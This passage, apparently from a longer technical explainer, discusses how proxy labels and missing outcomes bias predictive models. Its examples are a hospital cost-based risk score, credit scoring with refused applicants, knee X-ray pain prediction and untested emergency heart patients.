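Each model did best on the label it was trained on. But the choice of label affected who was selected much more than it affected how well the models predicted. Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group.

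A hospital that wanted the programme to save money would have lost little by selecting patients for chronic conditions instead of total cost. Patients selected for chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those selected for total cost. Avoidable costs are the ones that care management can hope to reduce, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home.

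Doctors could consider any patient above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the score, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

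The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. After accounting for the score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without adding race or changing the features or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

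### Risk scores since 2019

It is hard to tell how far the industry has followed. In a 2024 statement, Ron Wyden, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, named Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, as the tool's developer. According to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*, Obermeyer told the committee it was unclear whether the tool was still on the market. In written testimony, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risk" or "health needs". Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for tools whose developers state exactly what the tools predict.

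Medi-Cal, California's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has developed an algorithm that sorts members into low, medium and high risk every month. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (August 2026) describes 13 models: five for adults, five for children and three for pregnancy. None uses total cost as its label. All three groups have models that predict harmful health events. Adults and children also have models that predict social problems and failure to use care that the person probably needs.

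A label for underuse of care is almost the opposite of a cost label. Someone with a known illness who never sees a doctor costs little, so a cost model rates that person as low-risk, while California's underuse models can rate the same person as high-risk. Underuse is a major reason for high-risk ratings among adults.

The department trained the adult and child models on eight years of records covering more than 15 million people. It aimed to put no more than about 10% of members in the high-risk tier. That tier included 23% of the adults who later had one of the predicted outcomes, and just over half of the adults in the tier had such an outcome. As of August 2026, the state had not yet decided whether health plans would formally adopt the ratings.

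Researchers have also developed ways to detect a bad label before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) proposes a measure, AEq, that compares how readily a model learns from different groups' data. Among patients at high predicted risk, AEq differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among patients at low risk, it differed for every label, so a developer could not simply pick the label with no gap. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) presents consensus recommendations that publishers of health data flag labels at high risk of bias, including proxies such as cost used as a measure of need.

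Some formulas have to predict spending because they determine payments. The US government uses one of these formulas to pay private Medicare Advantage plans, and spending on these plans exceeds $450 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) tested two adjustments on data from 4.3 million people. One fits the formula to a fairer spending target for disadvantaged groups, and the other corrects the formula's predictions afterwards. Both met the target without making the formula less accurate. Someone still has to choose the target, because past records show only what plans spent on these groups, not what they should have spent.

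### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Developers who can't change the label can still choose the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, on the assumption that the model won't use any that don't help.

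Let Y* be the true outcome and Y the label, as before. X is the set of features already in the model, and W is a feature that the developer might add. The smaller model predicts E[Y | X]. The larger one predicts E[Y | X, W], written Ŷ below. Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' average squared errors, measured against the true outcome:

error of larger model − error of smaller model = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

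The variance term measures how much W changes the predictions for cases that otherwise look the same. The covariance term measures whether those changes track the true outcome. If the label is the true outcome, or differs from it only by random noise unrelated to the features, the covariance equals the variance, so the difference is negative or zero and the extra feature can't hurt. But if the changes are unrelated to the true outcome, or negatively correlated with it, the larger model is worse.

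The two districts in the crime section, which both had a true reoffending rate of 20%, illustrate this. A model that uses the district as an input predicts 10% for one and 5% for the other, and its average squared error is 162.5. A model without the district predicts 7.5% for everyone, and its average squared error is 156.25.

The theorem leads to a simple test for a single feature that enters the predictions in a straight line. The developer should leave W out if, among cases with the same X, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse:

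sign of E[Cov(Y*, W | X)] = − sign of E[Cov(Y, W | X)]

The theorem implies that W does harm whenever its slope against the true outcome is less than half its slope against the label. The feature should therefore be removed if the two slopes have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome once X is known.

Opposite signs can easily arise when X includes past labels. Suppose two people, like the two men in the crime section, have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, provided that where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. He or she is therefore less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score.

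Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with standardised variables for neighbourhood, behaviour and arrests. Their equations imply that the signs are opposite when the correlation between heavy policing and offending is below about 0.09. Under the half-slope rule, the smaller model is more accurate up to a correlation of about 0.38. The larger model always performed better on the arrest label.

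They then turned to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model used age and number of past arrests to predict rearrest, and the larger one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people committed further offences, so the researchers simulated it:

P(offence) = logistic(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρW)

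The logistic function turns any number into a probability, W is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of an offence in an ordinary district and, if ρ is −0.5, a 31% chance in a heavily policed one. The smaller model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the larger model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. A developer who includes the district is therefore making an assumption about ρ, knowingly or not. These results don't show which model is better for the real county.

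In the second data study, the researchers could check their models against a recorded measure of health. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted future cost. The larger one had 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the smaller one had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers compared how many patients each model would enrol who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model would enrol more of these patients at every programme size. It would also enrol more Black patients.

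Past costs help a model predict how much the health system will spend on a person, including how much less it spends on people with poor access to care. Without them, the model has to predict spending from illness, which brings its predictions closer to need. Removing past costs is a partial remedy for developers who have only a cost label, though a measure of health would be a better label if they have one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, it can help a developer decide which features to keep.

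### Chronic conditions also have to be diagnosed

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it is still a proxy. It comes from diagnosis codes, so an illness counts only after a doctor has found and recorded it. Access to care, which distorts the cost label, can distort this one too.

Blood tests can detect diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed, so researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from medical records. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 14% of both groups had diabetes, the recorded rates would be about 9.9% for the uninsured and 11.8% for the insured. A model trained on diagnoses would then predict a lower rate of diabetes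 for the uninsured, even though the true rates were equal.

Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, but Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) despite being sicker, so they had fewer routine opportunities for a diagnosis. If doctors missed a larger share of Black patients' conditions, the study understated the bias in the score. For example, if doctors had recorded 80% of Black patients' conditions and 90% of White patients', the recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8 at the enrolment threshold would correspond to about 6.0 and 4.2 true conditions.

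The laboratory results are useful because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diabetes diagnosis. They support the conclusion that Black patients were sicker at the same score, although they cover only patients who were tested. The count of conditions also ignores severity, so mild and disabling arthritis each count once.

The manufacturer's 84% improvement is less certain for the same reason. The researchers measured it in recorded chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a prediction of health, so the improvement may be smaller for patients whose illnesses nobody has recorded. California's underuse models have a similar limit. They identify people who don't get care despite a known health risk, so they may miss people who have never had a diagnosis.

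### Building the label's errors into the model

Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping the faulty label and describing its errors mathematically. Their Bayesian measurement models treat the true outcome as an unseen quantity and specify how it produces the label. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about an unknown number before seeing the data, and updates it using the data.

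In the diabetes model, each person has an unseen severity that depends on features such as age and weight. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but they are diagnosed only if it exceeds a higher threshold. This threshold is higher still for people without insurance, on the assumption that their symptoms must be worse before a doctor identifies the disease. The analyst fits the model to recorded diagnoses, then uses it to estimate the probability that a person's severity is above zero.

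An analyst can't set the thresholds from diagnoses alone, because a low recorded rate among uninsured people could mean either less diabetes or more missed cases. Mikhaeil and colleagues chose thresholds that reproduce the published figures of 29% and 16%. They also assumed that nobody is wrongly diagnosed.

They tested the model on a national health survey that measured blood sugar, so they could compare its predictions with the true outcome. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Adding insurance status as a feature made the predictions worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would predict. The measurement model also used insurance status, but its predicted risks closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. The share of people it classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit was a more accurate level of risk for each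 group. An accurate level matters if doctors send people for testing when their predicted risk passes a fixed cut-off.

The same approach is much less secure for crime. In a simple version of the arrest model, heavy policing adds α to a person's arrests directly. It is also associated with a difference of β in offending, and each unit of offending adds γ to arrests. Arrest records show only the total, α + βγ. If γ is 0.4, a total of 0.48 fits both an α of 0.4 with a β of 0.2 and an α of 0.28 with a β of 0.5. Offending accounts for 0.08 of the total in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and more arrest data won't help to choose between them.

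In simulations, the measurement model was nearly as accurate as a model trained on true offending, and its errors no longer depended on the neighbourhood. But the researchers had centred the priors for β and γ on the correct values, which they knew because they had generated the data. Moving either prior away from the correct value reduced accuracy, and a wrong β made the errors vary with the neighbourhood again. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that nobody can supply a reliable β for real crime. Analysts can still try a range of values and see how much the predictions change, which is harder when the assumption is implicit in an ordinary regression.

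The method therefore works best when someone has measured the true outcome for a representative sample, as the blood tests did for diabetes. If a label's errors differ by race, the correction also requires each person's race, and using it could be illegal unequal treatment.

### Knee pain and the doctor's grade

Expert judgement can also be a faulty measure of disease. Doctors assess knee osteoarthritis, a wearing away of the joint, by grading X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The scale comes from decades-old studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and many researchers have inferred that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

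Two researchers from the cost-score study helped test another explanation, that the doctor's grade misses real damage. With several colleagues, they trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images from 2,877 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They used the patient's own pain score for that knee as the label, instead of the conventional choice, the doctor's grade. The pain score came from a questionnaire about everyday movements and was already in the dataset.

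Pain is an imperfect label for joint damage because stress and other illnesses also affect it. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn about pain with causes outside the knee only if that pain was correlated with something visible in the image. The most worrying possibility was that the network had learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain on that basis. But its scores still predicted pain after the researchers accounted for race, and within racial groups they predicted it better than the doctor's grade did.

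In a separate group of 1,295 patients, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. Among knees that doctors had graded the same, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Among knees with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. The network's score also explained about twice as much of the pain gap between income groups as the doctors' grade did, and nearly four times as much of the gap between education groups.

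The racial makeup of the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctor's grade did. With racially mixed training sets of the same size, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%. The researchers also couldn't say what the network was detecting, so a surgeon can't check its prediction by looking at the X-ray.

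The choice of measure could still affect who gets a new knee, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. In a simulation, knees qualified for surgery if they had both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The data didn't include a trial of surgery on those additional knees, so it is unknown whether operating would relieve the pain.

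## Loans: the repayment record of people who were refused

A lender has almost the opposite problem from the hospital that used spending as its label. The lender's accounts record whether borrowers repay, which is very close to what it wants to know. Lenders define a bad loan differently (one may count a loan as bad after three months of missed payments, another only when it goes to debt collectors), but the measurement gap is usually small. The selection gap can be very large, because the accounts cover only people who got a loan.

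Lending Club, a US company that arranged personal loans online, published files on both the applicants it accepted and those it refused. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), it received 390,644 applications in 2012 and refused 337,277 of them, or 86%. Of the 53,367 borrowers it accepted, 8,644 defaulted. Without assumptions about how the refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

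Reject inference is the credit industry's name for methods that use data on refused applicants to correct a model trained on accepted ones. Here Y* is whether an applicant would repay if given the loan. Lenders have an advantage over courts because their decisions often come from a scorecard, a formula that turns recorded features into a risk score. Labels are missing at random if the lender follows its scorecard exactly and keeps all the features, but not if staff override the scorecard for reasons outside the file or if a new model can't use a feature that the scorecard relied on.

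### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest repair is to label the refused applicants with the old model and add them to the training data. Suppose 20% of accepted applicants in some score range defaulted, and the lender has refused 100 people in the same range. Labelling 20 of them as defaulters assumes they are like the accepted applicants, so it adds no new information. Hard cut-off augmentation labels refused applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk is above a chosen level and as repayers if it is below, which turns uncertain predictions into certain labels. Parcelling assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. If the lender thinks they are one and a half times as risky, it labels 30 of the 100 as defaulters. This can correct for unrecorded information, but only if the lender guesses the multiplier correctly.

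A more cautious version labels only some of the refused applicants. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, label those who most resemble the accepted applicants, because a model's predictions are less reliable for people unlike those in its training data.

Reweighting, the correction used earlier for the restaurant inspections, leaves the refused applicants unlabelled and gives more weight to accepted applicants if the lender refused most people like them. It assumes that labels are missing at random and that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. The second assumption is false if the lender has a strict cut-off.

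The third approach models acceptance and default together. It's meant for cases where the lender used information outside the file. Suppose loan officers accept people with unstable jobs only if they see something reassuring, such as a wealthy parent. The accepted people with unstable jobs will repay almost as well as everyone else, and a model trained on them will give job stability almost no weight.

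The economist James Heckman published a correction for this problem in 1979. It uses two equations:

acceptance score = γ·W + u (the lender accepts if this is above zero)

default score = β·X + v (a higher score means more risk)

W and X are recorded features, γ and β are their weights, and u and v stand for everything the file omits. If u and v are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the average v among accepted applicants with features W is

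ρ × φ(γ·W) / Φ(γ·W)

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the probability of acceptance. The fraction is about 0.1 for someone who had a 95% chance of acceptance and about 1.8 for someone who had a 10% chance. People accepted against the odds must have had something in their favour that the file doesn't show. Heckman's two-step method estimates the acceptance equation first, then adds the fraction to the default model as an extra feature. Its coefficient shows how far the unrecorded information was related to default.

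Heckman's method was designed for continuous outcomes. In 1985, Meng and Schmidt adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes with bivariate probit, a model that estimates the equations for acceptance and default together. Both methods assume that the errors are normally distributed, and in practice both need a feature that affects acceptance but not default, such as a branch's lending target that month. Without one, they can separate the effect of selection from the effects of the other features only by relying on the exact shape of the normal distribution.

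Banasik and Crook (2007) point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that a joint model helps only if the lender's decisions used information that predicts default and is missing from the new model. If a lender follows its scorecard exactly, its decisions have no unexplained part, u, that could correlate with default.

### Why a good scorecard leaves little to work with

Another type of correction relies on the reverse kind of feature, known as a shadow variable. It must predict repayment but have no influence on acceptance once the analyst accounts for repayment and the other features. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why lenders' files rarely contain one. A lender that is good at predicting default will use any characteristic that helps, so that characteristic will also affect acceptance. The exception is a pattern that the scorecard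 can't represent. For example, if the youngest and oldest borrowers were both risky, a scorecard that assumes a straight-line relationship between age and risk would miss that pattern.

Bücker re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written on 9,780 applicants to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, of whom 169 defaulted. The study used months at the current address as the shadow variable because this had no detectable effect on acceptance. But the variable barely predicted default either, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual minimum is 10. The study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay. Bücker's rough 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to 630,000.

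Reweighting was difficult with the same data. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, and one accepted applicant would have had to be counted 307 times.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Researchers can rarely tell whether these repairs work, because testing them requires repayment records for people who were refused. Banasik and Crook had data from a lender that occasionally accepted nearly all applicants, at its own expense, to avoid the need for reject inference. The data covered 12,208 people and showed which of them the lender would normally have refused.

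Models trained only on the normally acceptable applicants predicted repayment for all applicants as well as models trained on everyone did, so there was no shortfall for reject inference to correct. This is probably because the lender normally accepted two thirds of applicants and nearly 30% of those turned out to be bad risks, so the accepted group already contained plenty of examples of bad risks.

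The researchers then simulated stricter lenders. They built an acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales, and trained models on the top fifth, the top two fifths and so on. The table shows what percentage of people in held-out data each model classified correctly.

| Applicants used for training | Tested on the same accepted group | Tested on all applicants | Tested on all, after reweighting |
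|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 89.3% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| Top two fifths | 83.4% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Top three fifths | 79.2% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Top four fifths | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Everyone | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

For the strictest lender, the missing labels reduced accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. That matters because predicting that everyone would repay would have been right 66.6% of the time. But about 2.4 of those points were lost to a misplaced cut-off, and the lender could have recovered them by learning only what share of all applicants would repay.

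Reweighting made the results worse for all but the most lenient of these simulated lenders. With the strictest one, 37 accepted applicants represented 4,641 people, or about 125 each. Six of the 37 (16%) were bad risks, compared with 39% of all the people that lender refused. The accepted applicants whose application data most resembled that of refused applicants were still much better at repaying.

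Bivariate probit made almost no difference, because the unexplained parts of acceptance and default were almost uncorrelated. Under the strictest simulated acceptance rule, combining it with reweighting cut accuracy to 56.8%, worse than predicting that everyone would repay. These results come from one lender, and the stricter rules were simulated, so the corrections might work better where staff use more unrecorded information.

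### Loans granted by lottery

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had a more direct test in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. Monedo, a German company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper on the company's data, says these loans were granted without scoring. Like random tax audits, they show what the whole population of applicants is like. In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers accepted in the usual way.

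Monedo had accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If the two samples are comparable, those rates imply that roughly 73 to 84% of refused applicants would have been bad risks. Most refusals were therefore right, but a sizeable minority of those applicants would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the accepted applicants, with various repairs, and tested them on the random sample. The last column gives the share of loans that would go bad if the company accepted the best-scoring applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40%. AUC is the ranking measure from the bail section.

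| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman's two-step method | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

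The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, discards refused applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, and also those so similar that they would add little. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants it is most confident about, marking more as bad than as good. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats until performance stops improving. This method prevented about 18 bad loans per 1,000 compared with ignoring the refused applicants, while the established methods had little effect or did harm.

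The joint models may have had little to correct, because Monedo's decisions were fully automated. In the researchers' simulations, Heckman's method beat theirs only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

### Testing on accepted clients only

The missing labels harmed testing more than training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted clients alone, the typical error was 0.123, several times larger than the differences between most of the methods in the table. A lender that tests this way could easily pick the wrong method. Reweighting the test cases didn't help; the error was 0.128.

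Their alternative includes the refused applicants in the test and gives each one a random label, based on the risk that an earlier scorecard predicted. An applicant with a predicted risk of 70% counts as a defaulter in about 70% of the draws. The method measures the model's performance on each draw and averages the results. This cut the typical error in AUC to 0.011. The method relies on the earlier scorecard being roughly right about people whose repayments nobody saw, though in simulations even badly distorted predictions gave better estimates than leaving the refused applicants out.

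The researchers estimated the value of better testing by simulating a lender choosing what share of applicants to accept. They assumed an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a 50% loss on defaults. The new method of testing raised profit by $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 for the new method of training. The researchers call the first figure an 8% improvement in profit, but $29.27 is 8% of the loan, not of the profit on it. Elsewhere they put the largest gain at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. The gain from better testing is therefore uncertain, but either figure is much larger than the gain from using reject inference in training.

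### Retraining on the people the model accepted

Lenders update their models as new repayment records arrive, but those records cover only applicants the current model accepted. When an accepted applicant defaults, the mistake appears in the next round of training data, but the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go with a small example. Every applicant would repay. Each has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest. The model predicts

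P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

and the lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Training can set θ anywhere from 0 to a fixed limit.

If the lender could see everyone's repayments, the best θ would be 0. The model would predict 50% for everyone, and everyone would get a loan. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the people with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to its limit. With a limit of 5, the model gives the other 90% less than a 1% chance of repaying, and the lender never sees repayments from them that could correct this estimate.

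The example depends on an unusually restricted model that has no constant term. Most models have one, and adding it here would let the model predict a high chance of repayment for both groups. The example therefore shows how large the error can get, but not its usual size.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a more realistic lender over 500 rounds of retraining. Its model kept improving as repayments accumulated, but the bad-loan rate among the loans it approved was still, on average, about 6 percentage points higher than for a model trained on all applicants. Testing on accepted clients hid the problem, because it predicted a bad-loan rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%. Bias-aware self-learning recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance.

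Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants. Suppose 70% of accepted applicants with a credit score of 600 repay, and the lender assumes that this rate changes by at most 1 percentage point for every 5 points of score. The rate at a score of 550 is then between 60% and 80%. The method uses recorded repayments for accepted applicants and the less favourable end of such ranges for refused applicants. In a lending simulation, it came closer than the alternatives to a model with access to every label. But a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn the maximum rate of change from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

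### Fairness among people who never got a loan

Missing repayment records can also hide unequal treatment. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, and the lender accepts 80 from one and 40 from the other. The gap is 40 percentage points. But the lender has repayment records only for people it accepted, so the acceptance rate calculated from those records is 100% for both groups, and the gap is always zero.

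*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows the consequence in a simulation where credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default. Four methods that could not account for the missing labels left gaps of 30 to 41 points, even though some were designed to be fair. The paper's own method cut the gap to 3 points, but its financial reward was about 23% lower.

That method predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. Its predictions are least reliable for the kinds of people the lender has rarely accepted, so it penalises a lending policy for refusing them. As a result, the lender makes more loans to applicants whose risk is uncertain. If the predictions for one group are poor, the lender can reduce the harm by improving them or by refusing fewer people from that group.

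### The cost of lending to learn

A lender that accepts applicants at random doesn't need most of the assumptions behind reject inference, because it sets the odds of acceptance itself and unrecorded information can't influence who gets a loan.

However, these loans are expensive. Under the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on a random sample in which 66% of borrowers default, or nearly $160,000 on 1,967 loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that a lender may need much less than a full random sample. In their experiments on three real datasets, approving 2 to 5% of refused applicants was enough to reveal how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Accuracy, as usually measured, was still highest when the lender approved none of them, but the quality of the refusals improved when it approved some. A lender that judges the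 experiment by accuracy may therefore stop it too soon.

A lender can also limit how far below its normal cut-off it lends. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both this depth and how often the lender makes such loans. In its model, a lender that makes no loans below the cut-off can end up setting it too high and accepting too few people from minority groups. A depth limit reduces the lender's losses, but the lender learns nothing directly about people below the limit. Smaller loans would also reduce losses, but someone who repays $100 might not repay $1,000.

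Granting these loans raises a different ethical problem from a random tax audit, because the applicants asked for the loan and some of them benefit. In Monedo's random sample, about a third avoided serious arrears. But the lender is giving loans to people it has reason to think will struggle, and defaulting can bring debt collectors and make it harder to borrow again. If the lender makes these loans mainly to groups with few past loans, those groups get better access to credit but also have more of the defaults. Each borrower who defaults is responsible for the whole debt, while the lender can plan for its losses and spread them over thousands of loans.

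## Heart attacks: patients who were never tested

Doctors test only the emergency patients they are worried about for heart attacks, because the definitive test is expensive and occasionally causes a stroke. Often nobody finds out whether the others had a blocked artery. A hospital could in principle find out by testing patients at random, much as a lender can learn whether an applicant it would otherwise refuse will repay by granting the loan and waiting.

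### How doctors find a blockage

Here a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart muscle. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a slight squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux or a strained muscle can also cause. Emergency doctors start with two cheap tests: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. These tests help doctors estimate the risk but can't confirm a blockage.

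Doctors confirm a blockage in the heart's arteries with catheterisation, which costs about $28,000. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a small metal tube called a stent. Doctors sometimes order a stress test first, for about $4,000, to see how the heart responds to exercise. A patient with a negative result may not need catheterisation, but one with a positive result still does.

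*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; journal version 2022) examines 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. It excludes patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, who might not benefit from treatment. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of the visits. The true outcome, Y*, is whether the patient had a blockage, and S equals 0 for the 97.1% of visits after which doctors ordered neither test.

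For the tested patients, the label was whether they received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, and 14.6% did. The researchers treat this as equivalent to a positive test, because a cardiologist shouldn't put someone through emergency catheterisation without intending to treat any blockage it finds. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) calls the test result a good but imperfect proxy. It depends less on opinion than the doctors' judgements that many medical models are trained to copy.

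The model combined gradient boosting with a linear model and used 16,405 features drawn from the patient's previous two years of medical records and the main symptom staff noted on arrival. The researchers left out ECG and troponin results from the visit itself because doctors choose which patients get those tests.

### Tests that were not worth doing

The recorded labels are enough to show that doctors test too many low-risk patients. If a test found nothing to treat, the patient would have lost little by going without it. The analyst only has to consider changes whose results are already recorded, as with contraction in the bail study.

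In the held-out data, 1% of tests led to treatment among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% among the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer converted these rates into a cost per year of life saved, using patients' life expectancy and trials suggesting that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by about a quarter. Testing cost $1,352,466 per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth.

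The average cost was $89,714, below a commonly used limit of $150,000, so testing looked worthwhile overall. But 62.4% of the tests were on patients whose predicted risk was too low for testing to meet that limit. The true share is probably higher, because the label counted a test as a success even if the stent that followed was unnecessary.

### Why the researchers did not fill in the missing results

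The model also gave high scores to many patients whom doctors hadn't tested. Doctors had found 266 blockages in the held-out data. If the model's predictions were right, there were another 2,738 among the high-risk untested patients, and doctors were missing about nine in ten blockages. That is very hard to believe, since emergency departments missed only 2 to 11% of blockages even before these tests were common.

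The likely explanation is that doctors had information the model lacked. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the medical records. Twenty have an abnormal ECG, and half of those have a blockage. The other 80 have a normal ECG, and 5% of them have a blockage. Doctors test all 20 patients with an abnormal ECG and 20 of those with a normal one, and find 11 blockages, a rate of 27.5%. A model without the ECG applies that rate to the 60 untested patients and predicts 16.5 blockages. Because all 60 had a normal ECG, the true number is about three.

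To test this explanation, the researchers trained a neural network on the raw tracings of patients who had an ECG. Adding the tracing lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the untested patients in the highest-risk group. The original model had therefore overestimated their risk. Doctors also have information that the ECG doesn't capture, such as how a patient looks and what they say.

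The tracing may not explain the whole drop. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021), the new model also learned from a different label, which counted treatment for tested patients and later heart problems or death for untested ones. It had a feature showing whether doctors had tested the patient, too. Either change could lower the predictions for untested patients. The 2,738 predicted blockages would be implausible whatever the neural network had found.

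Kleinberg and colleagues filled in outcomes for jailed defendants, then checked how much their results depended on the assumption they used to do so. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used their model only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then looked for recorded evidence of what had happened to those patients. This approach can miss doctors' mistakes if the model is poor, but the model's predictions can't create false evidence of them.

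### Heart problems in the next 30 days

An untreated blockage often has consequences, so the researchers looked for three kinds of event in the 30 days after each visit: a heart attack diagnosis confirmed by a troponin test, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, and death from any cause. Under doctors' guidelines for deciding whom to test, an event rate above 2% is too high for an untested group.

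Only 1.1% of untested patients had one of these events, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. These groups are small because the researchers set the boundaries using tested patients, who were generally at higher risk. The top group contained 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 90 visits in the held-out data, with 14 events. The four highest-risk groups together contained 6.9% of untested patients, and each had an event rate clearly above 2%.

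Later events are also a proxy for a blockage. In the study's model, the event rate among untreated patients is

P(event) = μ + ζ × P(blockage)

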